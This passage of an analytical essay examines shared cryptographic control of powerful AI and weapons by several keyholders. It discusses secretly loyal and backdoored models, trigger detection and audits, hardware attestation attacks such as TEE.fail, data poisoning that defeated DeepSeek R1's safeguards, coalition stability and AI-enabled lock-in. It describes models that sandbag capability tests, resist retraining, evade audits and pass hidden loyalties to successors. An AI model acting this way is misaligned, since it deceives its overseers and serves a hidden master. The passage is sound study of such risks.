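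It is hard to find AI advisers that make independent mistakes, because only a few companies make the best models and they train them on much of the same text. Suppose each of two advisers misses 10 of every 100 deceptive orders. Both would miss only about one if their mistakes were unrelated, but if eight of the 10 were the same, a keyholder who consulted both would still miss eight. Asking more advisers also produces more false alarms. If each objected to 5% of legitimate orders, independently of the others, a keyholder who refused whenever any of three advisers objected would refuse about 14% of them.

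The advisers may also rely on the same evidence. Five honest AI systems that read one forged intelligence report could all recommend the same disastrous order. Keyholders from different governments could check the report against their own satellites and agents, but five officials of one government would probably all depend on the same agencies. An adviser less capable than the system that wrote the plan may also fail to see what the plan would do. The keyholder could refuse any order that the adviser can't explain, but would then give up some of the plans that made the stronger system worth having.

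Keyholders can reduce their dependence on advisers by separating what an order permits from the reasons for it. A signing device could display the permitted drones, area, duration and use of force in a fixed vocabulary, without involving AI, and the signature would cover exactly those terms. A dishonest adviser might still persuade a keyholder that a six-hour patrol was necessary, but could not disguise a month-long bombing campaign as a patrol. This doesn't work for an order to install new model weights, because the device could display only the file's fingerprint, which doesn't show how the model would behave.

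## Control by those who build and update the system

In the harbour example, five keyholders decide whether an AI agent may use its drones. Other people train the agent, make the chips and write the software for the gate that checks signatures. They may be able to take control without any keyholder's approval.

As with emergency overrides, the real threshold is the smallest number of people who can gain the same power by any route. If one engineer at the supplier can install new software for the gate, the threshold is one, even if all five keyholders must sign every order.

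### Loyalties that pass from model to model

Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the most likely source of secret loyalties in AI systems. Today a chief executive would need skilled staff to help plant one, and any of them might refuse or report the plan. AI systems that obediently did this work would remove that obstacle, and each secretly loyal generation of models could pass the loyalty on to its successors, including models that design or control weapons. An army that carefully tested its own systems might still miss a loyalty that began in models it never saw. A secretly loyal model could also deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities, so that outsiders underestimated it.

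In the nearest known case, users found in July 2025 that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. No one has proven that this was deliberate. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI acknowledged the behaviour and said it was unintended and arose from information the model had about its own origins.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives reasons to think that a lasting loyalty would be hard to plant. A loyalty added nine months into a year of training has to survive the last three months and the training that developers continue after release, so the attacker would probably have to make the model resist retraining. The attacker also has to tell the AI systems doing the research what to do, in fairly plain language. A company that logs what people ask of its AI systems could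 search for such requests without understanding everything the systems do. This works only if the people under suspicion cannot edit the logs or turn off logging, so an outside body should keep a copy.

Forethought also proposes separate teams for each stage of development and several reviewers for all code, but these defences become expensive once AI writes most of the code. If AI systems wrote a million lines a day and a person could carefully review 2,000, having two people read every line would take 1,000 reviewers. A company would probably hand most of the reviewing to AI systems too. According to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), separating teams also concentrates power among the few people who know how the whole process fits together.

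Buying from several suppliers limits how many machines share the same secret loyalty, but a minority may be enough for a coup. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that a plotter could succeed with 10% of military AI systems if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A k-of-n rule could cause this inaction, because it blocks commands that lack enough signatures. If plotters cut off three of five keyholders, the secretly loyal machines would act while the properly controlled ones stayed idle. Designers could let a smaller group order the machines to defend the legislature, but that would lower the threshold for using force.

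### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a pattern in the input that switches on behaviour the model does not otherwise show. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some triggers are practically impossible to find. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a program that approves loans. The program passes every accuracy test, but the company can tell customers how to alter a few digits of an application so that the program always approves it.

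Their proofs cover two situations. In the first, the bank can only submit applications and see the answers. The company can then take any classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, and add a trigger based on digital signatures. Without the company's secret key, nobody could feasibly find even one input on which the altered program behaves differently from the original. In a system that officially requires three of five keyholders to give an order, such a trigger would act as an extra private key that lets the trainer alone bypass them all.

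In the second situation, the bank can inspect all the weights and training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trigger could still escape detection, but they proved this only for two simple kinds of model. Both proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice.

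Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the second result to networks with many layers. Even an observer with unlimited computing power could not reliably distinguish their altered networks from unaltered ones. The result applies only to networks that meet strict conditions, including a first layer of fixed random numbers, and the trigger only makes two different inputs produce nearly the same output. They describe a 2024 extension to language models as far from practical.

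Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a remedy that would suit rival keyholders. Several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate the random numbers together, much as keyholders can generate a key together. The developer would then have to prove that it had used those numbers, which would take considerably more computing than the training itself. The remedy also assumes that everyone has agreed on the training procedure, so it does not help if the developer designs it.

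Someone who can only slip examples into the training data is in a weaker position than the people who run the training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that if a model learns the rule for a trigger only from the labels on poisoned examples, a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn it too. In tests on four language models, the defender could learn every trigger that worked for the attacker. But the defender first needs examples of the trigger, and the proof does not cover someone who sets the weights directly or chooses the random numbers, both of which the people who run the training can do.

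By late 2026 researchers could find many planted triggers without being told what to look for, at least in small models. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a clean model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two models still differed. In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain when a prompt showed obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Both the exact trigger and prompts on closely related subjects stood out.

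Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts this way and scored each ranking by how near the top it put the relevant groups, with 1 as a perfect score. The method scored 0.91 for one planted trigger, compared with 0.31 for a random order. For another trigger, a fixed code word, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. They tried one way to evade the method, and it did not work without weakening the hidden behaviour.

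Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared altered models with the original. In 11 of 12 settings, their best method listed a word that named the hidden behaviour among its first ten results. A real auditor would still have to recognise that word as suspicious. One kind of evasion defeated the methods that compare weights, and another defeated those that compare outputs or internal activity, so no method withstood both.

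Both teams needed the suspect model's weights and a clean model for comparison. When keyholders examine the most capable model in the world, the only similar models available for comparison may be the same developer's earlier ones, which may have the same loyalty.

### Who can change the software and the weights

Requiring k of n keyholders to sign every update is the obvious defence against a lone engineer at the supplier. Petrie and Aarne's chip design already includes such a rule for firmware. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve a new model before a company puts it into service, and that someone independent check that the model the company runs is the approved one. They would also require several approvals for changes to the training data and to the filters that screen it.

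Some of the signers should work outside the company. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews.

Requiring approval also slows repairs. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in the gate, they may finish before three keyholders have reviewed the fix, unless engineers can use an emergency pause in the meantime.

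How well signers can check an update depends on what is changing.

| Change | How a keyholder's own engineers could check it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Software for the gate or chips | Read the source code, build the program themselves and compare fingerprints | A flaw that every reviewer misses |
| A new key on the list | Confirm the key with its owner in person | An owner who secretly works for somebody else |
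| Moving approved weights to another machine | Compare fingerprints | Anything already hidden in the weights |
| New weights | Repeat all or part of the training | A loyalty that comes from the training data |
| New chips | Take some apart and examine them | Tampering in the chips that nobody opened |

New weights are the hardest to check. Fingerprints can verify a finished model, but Banerjee and Aarne point out that weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed fingerprint to compare. They call for research into training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly.

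Repeating a whole training run could cost as much as the original, so inspectors would probably repeat only samples of it. Suppose a developer saves the weights after each of 1,000 stretches of training, and inspectors repeat 50 stretches chosen at random. They have a 5% chance of catching tampering confined to one stretch, and about a 93% chance if it affects 50. But if the loyalty comes from the training data, an exact repeat will reproduce it and the fingerprints will match.

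Even outsiders can influence the training data. Banerjee and Aarne describe how in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the text to train its R1 model, and users could then get around the model's safeguards. They also cite a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents can plant a trigger in models with up to 13 billion weights.

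Keyholders would have to repeat these checks often. If a developer updates its model every month, keyholders have new weights to approve each time, and an audit of the previous version doesn't cover the changes.

### Physical access to trusted hardware

Many of these arrangements rely on trusted hardware to keep secrets from the machine's owner. In autumn 2025 researchers showed that an owner could get around some of the most widely used protections. A team that included researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium built a device for about $50 that they used to attack Intel and AMD servers, a method they called Battering RAM. Researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix developed another attack, TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment and worked on newer servers.

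Both attacks required physical access to the server, and TEE.fail also required full control of the server's ordinary software. Those conditions would stop most hackers, but a government that hosts the data centre already meets them. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

TEE.fail reports extracting keys that Intel hardware uses to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine appear to be running the approved program. If the keyholders' servers release their shares to any machine with a valid attestation, they would then send the attacker enough shares to decrypt the model weights.

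The damage this does depends on what the hardware protects. A government would have to defeat the protection on thousands of chips to escape a licensing scheme, but it might need to break into only one server to copy the weights, and no later repair could undo the copying.

Keyholders can reduce the danger by accepting attestations only from listed machines and having their own staff guard those machines, as American personnel guarded the Thor warheads. The guards would have to be present from the day the machines arrived, because somebody could tamper with the machines before they were installed.

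Guards do not protect against the chipmaker, which can certify its own attestation keys. Designers could build the gate with hardware from two rival manufacturers and require both devices to pass each command, so that neither manufacturer could send a command alone. This would not protect the weights. If either manufacturer's chips can decrypt and run the whole model, adding the second manufacturer's chips gives a thief another place to steal the weights.

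### Models outside the arrangement

A ruler who cannot bypass the keys may be able to use a different model, such as a copy made before the developer encrypted the weights or a new model trained on chips the keyholders do not control. Forethought warns that once AI systems do AI research, a small group could develop increasingly capable models without involving anyone else. When it published its report in April 2025, no rule required companies to disclose how capable their internal models were.

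The keys therefore give their holders power only to the extent that the model they protect is better than those available outside the arrangement. Being cut off from a model with a two-year lead would be a serious loss, but if the lead is two months, a keyholder who refuses to sign may delay the others by only that long.

Faster research can shrink that advantage without any theft. Suppose the shared model took 100 days to train on a project's entire supply of chips. A faction that secretly diverted a tenth of the chips would need 1,000 days to train a similar model. If better methods cut the computing required to a tenth, the faction would need only 100 days.

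Requiring several keyholders to sign commands to weapons helps even when the AI's weights are no longer exclusive. Drones that accept only commands signed by three of five keyholders will reject unsigned commands from an outside model or a human. The outside model would have to break into the drones or help build new ones, and Forethought describes both as routes to a coup. Forethought recommends using AI to strengthen the security of critical systems before the same abilities become widely available. It also recommends government oversight of any weapons development that relies on powerful AI.

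Finding a hidden project is a separate task. Forethought wants AI companies to tell trusted outsiders who is using their systems, for what purpose and with how much computing power. An inspector could compare those reports with the electricity a data centre uses and the chips it has bought. The comparison might expose a large training run but would probably miss a copied model running on a few machines.

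### Auditors and their tools

Outside auditors could in principle check for all these problems. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how well auditors can find a secret loyalty by questioning a model. They trained models of three sizes to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of the intended conversations and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

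Lamerton and Roger then tried five fixed methods of questioning, such as asking the models directly or starting an answer for them to finish. None revealed the loyalty when the auditor didn't know which politician it served, even if the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger it. With the politician's name, the best method succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model, and most of the others failed almost every time. An automated auditor that held longer conversations did no better without the name.

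*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that auditors could test for each plausible beneficiary of a secret loyalty. It estimates that there are about 25 high-priority suspects, mostly heads of AI companies and senior officials, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 if auditors include company insiders. Auditors would also have to guess which conditions trigger the loyalty. With 100 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination of suspect and condition, testing 25 suspects would take 50,000 conversations and testing 2,000 would take four million. A government could afford the smaller search, but the 100 conditions might not include the right one.

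Auditors can also raise false alarms. When the automated auditor knew both the politician and the condition, it drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the smallest model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations before any loyalty training. Auditors therefore have to compare a model's answers about the suspected beneficiary with its answers about similar people.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI system rate 100 conversations from each set of training data. When one in eight conversations was poisoned, five of the seven rated most worrying were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three rated most worrying was, which would still be enough to prompt an investigation. But *A research agenda for secret loyalties* notes that data that looks harmless can also pass on hidden traits, and a developer with something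 to hide could give the auditors different data.

Forethought recommends giving auditors access to the model's internals, training data, code and the record of changes to it. Banerjee and Aarne judge that audits of data and models remain significantly underdeveloped, as do the other defences they discuss. The largest model Lamerton and Roger tested had 32 billion weights, about a thirtieth as many as the largest public models. Keyholders asked to approve a frontier model's weights today could confirm that they had the right file and might find a crude trigger, but a clean audit would be weak evidence that the model had no secret loyalty.

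The auditors' tools could also be compromised by whoever built them. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a trigger in a safety classifier, an AI system that screens another model's inputs and outputs. The classifier's performance fell so little that ordinary testing could miss the change. If the suspect developer supplied the classifier, keyholders would need another tool to check it, and a reason to trust that tool too.

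Using rival suppliers can break this chain even if none of them can be trusted. If models from three competing companies examine the same code, a model with a hidden loyalty still has to get past the other two, unless they serve the same person. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes this as one of the defenders' main advantages, since one person is unlikely to have corrupted every leading company. But it also predicts that one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the rest. Its competitors' models might then be unable to understand what they were examining.

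An older model can also help. If several governments copied and fingerprinted it before a suspect joined the company, their copies cannot contain a loyalty that the suspect planted later, though they become less useful as newer models surpass them.

The chain can also end at a part simple enough for people to check themselves. Each keyholder's engineers can read a short program that counts signatures. They can also trace the wiring of an off-switch that cuts power to a data centre, and test the switch every month. The switch would not stop a copy running elsewhere or a drone with its own battery, and somebody would still have to notice in time that the model was serving the wrong person.

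## Would a few rulers keep the bargain

Keyholders who are satisfied with the hardware, the software and the model still have to trust one another. Suppose three rulers share a powerful AI system and each gets a third of the benefits. Each would rather have everything. They face a commitment problem, because no higher authority can enforce their promises not to seize power later.

An example with invented figures shows how such a bargain can fail. Suppose three rulers share power equally, and a ruler who attempts a takeover gets everything if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. On average, an attempt is better than sharing if its chance of success is above one in three. But if a ruler sees a 40% chance that one of the others will strike first and win, staying loyal is worth only 60% of a third, or 20% of the total. A takeover with a one-in-four chance of success then looks better than waiting.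 The others can make the same calculation, so all three may end up plotting even if they would prefer to keep sharing.

### Dictators and their allies

Dictators have this problem with the generals, ministers and party leaders who keep them in power. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, traces it to two features of dictatorship: no independent authority can enforce an agreement between the dictator and these allies, and either side may resort to violence. A dictator can use the office to take power from the allies, and their only effective deterrent is the threat to remove the dictator.

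Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 by means outside the constitution, and could establish what happened to 303 of them. Insiders from the government, the security forces or the leader's own circle removed 205. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. The count leaves out leaders who died naturally or left through an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession, so it does not measure how often power-sharing fails. In some of the 205 removals, allies may even have been punishing a leader for overreaching, as the deterrent requires.

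The deterrent can also weaken over time. Svolik (2009), in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, distinguishes contested dictatorships, where the allies can still credibly threaten a coup, from established ones, where they no longer can. A dictator moves gradually from the first to the second. Because a coup may fail and its leaders may die for it, the allies can find it safer to tolerate a small grab for power, but each grab makes a later coup less likely to succeed. Stalin started as the first among equals and became too powerful for his colleagues to remove. Svolik expects such careers to be rare but to recur in all kinds of dictatorship.

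Keyholders could lose control the same way. Few would risk confronting a colleague for appointing one loyal successor or putting new guards on one data centre, but several such changes together might give that colleague control.

### Making violations visible

Some dictators nevertheless create parties, legislatures and councils that may constrain them. Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, argue that these institutions help dictatorships survive, partly by reducing secrecy. Allies who cannot see what the dictator is doing may miss a real grab for power, or rebel against one they only imagined. A council with known members, fixed meetings and written rules makes the bargain easier to check, because its members will notice if the dictator stops calling meetings or makes decisions without them.

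Boix and Svolik argue that power-sharing succeeds only when the allies can also credibly threaten to rebel, and that institutions become ineffective or break down if power within the group is too unbalanced for such a threat. China's recent history fits the argument. Svolik's book presents Chinese leadership politics since Jiang Zemin as a success, with the main party and state bodies meeting regularly under formal rules. Those bodies still exist, but Xi Jinping has since accumulated far more power than his immediate predecessors, and in 2018 China abolished the presidency's two-term limit.

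A threshold signature resembles such a council, except that an order physically fails if too few members agree. But Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a leader only if they give other elites access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers and limits the leader's discretion over power and resources. By that test, a defence minister who has a key and an army constrains a leader more than a retired judge who has only a key.

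Rulers who choose their own partners may well prefer the judge, or somebody weaker. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) write that dictators commonly hire loyalists for jobs that require competence, and explain this as a way to stay in power.

Some rulers do share power durably. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, observe that regimes founded in rebellion typically last a long time. During a long war, rebel leaders have to give their commanders real control to win battles. After victory, the shared history of leaders and commanders makes their promises to each other credible. This eases the guardianship dilemma, in which an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow one.

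The finding is evidence that such bargains do not always collapse, but it may not apply to AI. The rebel leaders shared power because they could not win without their commanders. A ruler whose AI systems can do the commanders' work has less reason to start sharing power, and rival heads of government have not spent years fighting side by side, as the rebels had.

### Which ruling groups hold together

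*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) examines which ruling groups can last when no promise is binding. The final version appeared in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*.

In their model, each person has a fixed amount of power. Some members of a ruling group can expel the others if

power of the members who want the expulsion > α × power of the whole group

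Under simple majority rule, α is 1/2. Anyone expelled loses all power, and the survivors divide the benefits in proportion to their own power. Everyone therefore gains from having fewer partners, as long as they are not expelled next. They foresee this risk, so they will not join an expulsion that would leave them open to being expelled themselves.

A ruling group is a self-enforcing coalition if it contains no smaller self-enforcing coalition able to expel the rest. The definition isn't circular, because a single ruler has no partners who could expel them and is therefore automatically self-enforcing. Larger groups can then be checked in order of size.

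When rulers have exactly equal power and decide by simple majority, a group of two is stable because neither has more than half the power. A group of three is unstable because two of them can expel the third, after which neither can expel the other. A group of four is stable because it would take three to expel the fourth, and each of those three knows that a group of three doesn't last.

Now suppose three rulers have powers of 3, 4 and 5, so any two can outweigh and expel the third. If the ruler with 4 suggests expelling the ruler with 5, the ruler with 3 should refuse, because the ruler with 4 could then expel the ruler with 3. The weaker member of any other pair has the same reason to refuse, so all three stay.

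If one of two rulers is even slightly stronger, that ruler has a majority and can expel the other. Pairs are therefore unsafe, which makes groups of three safe. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones.

In this model, rulers can also expel the strongest among them. Suppose a fourth ruler with a power of 10 joins the three with 3, 4 and 5. The three hold 12 of the 22 units, enough to expel the newcomer, and they are stable afterwards. Siding with the newcomer would be a mistake for any of them, because the newcomer could then expel whoever had helped. But a newcomer with a power of 13 would outweigh the other three combined and could expel them all. A ruler whose power is growing quickly is therefore in most danger shortly before becoming unbeatable, because the others have a reason to act while they still can.

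Requiring more than two thirds of the power for an expulsion makes three equal rulers stable, because any two of them have exactly two thirds. But it does not make every group safer. If the rulers have powers of 3, 4 and 5, the two stronger ones hold 9 of the 12 units and can expel the weakest. Neither can then expel the other, because the stronger has only 5 of the remaining 9 units. Under simple majority rule, 5 of 9 would be enough, so the middle ruler would not help expel the weakest for fear of being expelled next.

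Working through the definition for larger groups gives an irregular pattern.

| Number of rulers | Exactly equal power, simple majority | Slightly unequal power, simple majority | Exactly equal power, more than two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Stable | Unstable | Stable |
| 3 | Unstable | Stable | Stable |
| 4 | Stable | Unstable | Unstable |
| 5 | Unstable | Unstable | Stable |
| 6 | Unstable | Unstable | Unstable |
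| 7 | Unstable | Stable | Unstable |
| 8 | Stable | Unstable | Stable |
| 9 | Unstable | Unstable | Unstable |

The results in this table depend on everyone knowing how much power everyone else has and thinking several moves ahead. Real rulers do neither reliably, so designers shouldn't use the table to choose the number of keyholders. In 43 BC Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus divided the government of Rome among themselves. Octavian stripped Lepidus of power in 36 BC and defeated Antony at Actium five years later. In the model, Antony would have seen the danger and protected Lepidus. The model is more useful for showing that a partner's safety depends on what the others expect to happen to themselves once that partner loses power.

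### If keys were the only power

Acemoglu and colleagues did not write about cryptography, so applying their reasoning to keys is an inference. The simplest starting assumption is that keys are the only source of power.

Suppose rulers A, B and C command an AI army under a 2-of-3 rule. A and B can sign an order to arrest C, and they don't need C's signature for later orders. The rule still requires two signatures, so afterwards neither A nor B can give an order without the other.

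Without the keys, B might have refused to join the plot for fear of being next. The keys protect B because they make A and B exactly equal and prevent either from acting alone. Cryptography can therefore solve the plotters' commitment problem as well as the group's.

The same reasoning applies to larger groups. Under a k-of-n rule, any k keyholders can act together, and each of them is needed. The other n − k are disposable, which in MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would be three countries out of nine. If the k removed the others, they would have no spare keyholders, and a single death or refusal could stop the system. This gives them some reason to keep the others, or to replace them with people who will do as they are told.

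A threshold of half or less is even worse. Under a 2-of-4 rule, two rival pairs could each order the same army to arrest the other.

Under a 3-of-3 rule, no two rulers can use the AI to remove the third, because the third would have to sign the order for their own arrest. But any one ruler can also block the other two, so deadlock becomes far more likely, as the earlier calculation for unanimous rules showed.

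Designers could try requiring three of five signatures for ordinary orders and all five for changing the list of keyholders. Three rulers could not then delete the keys of the other two, but they could still sign an ordinary order to secure the building where one of the other two lives. The program that counts signatures could not detect that the order was aimed at a keyholder.

### Money, guards and data centres

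Rulers also have kinds of power that a count of keys doesn't measure. A ruler with guards can arrest a keyholder, one with money can buy chips and hire engineers, and one who owns a data centre may be able to run a different model in it. Whoever has update authority can change the rule itself.

Suppose three rulers share an AI system under a 3-of-3 rule, and their power outside the arrangement is 6, 2 and 1. They are equal as keyholders. If they quarrel and one refuses to sign, the AI system stops, but the quarrel continues with soldiers, money and whatever other AI they have. The strongest ruler has 6 of the 9 units of outside power and can expel the other two. If their outside powers were 3, 4 and 5 instead, the group would be stable even without the keys.

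This suggests that shared keys are most reliable among partners who already had roughly equal power, much as Boix and Svolik argue about councils and parties. A key is worth less to a weak partner than it appears, unless it comes with something else, such as the partner's own staff at the data centre.

Outside power also affects how partners with equal keys divide the benefits, even if nobody uses force. Suppose running the system together is worth 12 units a year. In a deadlock, ruler A would still get 6 from other AI systems, and B and C would get nothing. Economists often assume that bargainers split the gain from agreeing equally. That gain is 6, or 2 each, so A ends up with 8 and the others with 2 each. Although all three have a veto, A gets more because it would still have 6 in a deadlock.

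These differences may grow. If the AI system's work makes each ruler richer in proportion to the data centres they own, the ruler with the most will pull further ahead every year. The others may then decide that waiting is more dangerous than acting, as in the example of the ruler with a power of 10.

### Whether cryptography improves the odds

Cryptography would help mainly by making a takeover slower and less likely to succeed. If one ruler had sole technical control of an AI army, a takeover might be over in a night, before anyone could organise against it. If it had a 50% chance of success, it would be well worth trying on the earlier assumptions. With working keys, that ruler would first have to train another model, divert chips or win over the guards, all of which takes time and may leave traces. If this cut the chance of success to 10%, a takeover would not be worth attempting even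 for a ruler who saw a 40% chance of being overthrown first. The other rulers would face the same obstacles, so each ruler ought to be less afraid of being overthrown.

Keys also give the allies a milder option than a coup. The allies in Svolik's account may tolerate small grabs for power because rebelling is so dangerous. A keyholder who notices that a colleague has replaced the guards at a data centre could refuse to sign anything until the old guards are back. Refusing requires no troops, and its effect on the shared system is certain. The keyholder can also match the length of the refusal to the seriousness of the violation, from a day to a year.

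But withholding a signature hurts only a partner who needs the shared system. Each ruler therefore has a reason to build up power that the keys do not cover, such as a private model, a loyal security service or a few engineers at the supplier. A ruler might want these purely as insurance, but the others cannot easily tell insurance from preparation for a takeover. This revives the suspicion that the keys were meant to reduce. Keyholders who watch only the signatures may also miss this buildup.

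Both arguments can be right, and which matters more depends largely on how far the shared model is ahead of anything available outside the arrangement. A long lead gives the other keyholders time to discover a rival project, refuse their signatures and prepare. To keep its keys effective, a group would therefore have to inspect its members' other AI projects, guards and chip purchases, which is much more intrusive than asking each member to keep a number secret.

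No group of rulers has yet shared an AI system in this way, so there is no direct evidence of how they would behave.

### How the Pentagon treated a supplier's veto

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shows how one powerful party reacted to a limit someone else had set. The limit was a contract term, and the two sides were a company and its customer rather than partners in government.

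According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had been using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not directly see how the department used the model.

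In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance when they wrote existing law. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

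Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. If Anthropic did not accept the department's terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

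Anthropic refused. On 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department cancelled its contracts with the company, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor.

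The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. By then the government no longer relied on its claim that Anthropic could access Claude once it was running on the department's systems. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, considering a designation under a different law, ruled two to one for the department. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorized work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November Morse thought the court probably would (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case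 Next?*).

The department's side has a serious argument about who should decide. Writing for the conservative America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the California ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. At the appeals hearing in May, two of the judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools, along with the government's distrust of the supplier, was reason enough to see a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

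The dispute matters for shared keys because it shows how the department responded to a veto it disliked. It tried to replace and punish its partner, and threatened to compel it, each time using power that the contract did not cover. Hegseth's remark about other suppliers also accurately described Anthropic's weakness, which was the same one Britain had with its key to the Thor missiles.

Anthropic still had some bargaining power. The department wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, even while forbidding contractors to use the model. Immediately after the ban, the department was still pursuing a deal and told the company "we are very close here". By August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on the company's newer model, Mythos. A partner with something valuable and hard to replace can keep some bargaining power even after the stronger side has tried to drop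 that partner.

If Claude Gov had needed a fresh signature from Anthropic every week, the company could have enforced its two limits, but the department would probably not have bought the model, since it had objected so strongly even to a written veto. The key would also have given Anthropic the kind of hold over military systems that the government said it feared, and the government might have used the Defense Production Act to try to force the company to sign. A strong party is likely to accept someone else's key only when it has no good alternative, and to start looking for one soon afterwards.

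Anthropic, the weaker side in the dispute, could go to court, and one court set aside part of the punishment. In a quarrel among rulers, such as Svolik's dictators and their allies, the weaker side has no such court. Yet even the judge who ruled for Anthropic accepted that the department was free to choose its suppliers, so the ruling did not restore the two limits. Forethought considers companies badly placed to police governments, partly because contracts often forbid them to keep any data about how officials use their models. But it credits the dispute with bringing autonomous weapons and surveillance to the attention of Congress. If Congress wrote a limit into law, it would apply to every supplier, so the department could not escape it by switching suppliers.

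## Could shared control become permanent rule by a few

If a few rulers kept their agreement to share control, they would be safer from one another, but everyone else would be subject to whatever they agreed on. The protections that stop one keyholder from seizing power might also stop the public from removing the group.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours says in *Extreme power concentration* that power is still fairly widely spread. Over two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP. The organisation warns that AI could leave a tiny number of people in control, with no effective oversight. In the past, people have eventually overthrown or outlived such rulers, but some writers think AI could change that.

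### How AI could make a regime last

In *AGI and Lock-in*, which sets out the main argument, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say that a feature of society becomes locked in when the range of ways it could turn out in the long run narrows sharply. MacAskill builds on their work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He stresses that lock-in does not require change to be impossible, since rulers might be able to change their rules but never do so.

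Suppose a dominant country or alliance wants to preserve a constitution. It trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce that constitution and gives it authority over police and military machines, which also prevent anyone from building machines that would disobey. The rulers store copies of the AGI's weights in several places so that no single accident can destroy them all. As the working systems learn and change, the rulers reload the original to check that the newer versions still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

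Such a regime would not need officers like Colonel Kim or its population's labour. It might not even need to watch for rebels. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose designers choose their preferences, so a dictator could create subjects who sincerely support the regime.

Two countries could make a treaty permanent in much the same way. Each would have to verify that all of the other country's police and military AI would obey the treaty. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle if researchers learn to read a model's goals from its weights. Auditors currently struggle to find a secret loyalty even in fairly small models.

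The rulers would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can probably hold power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then uses those 20 to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

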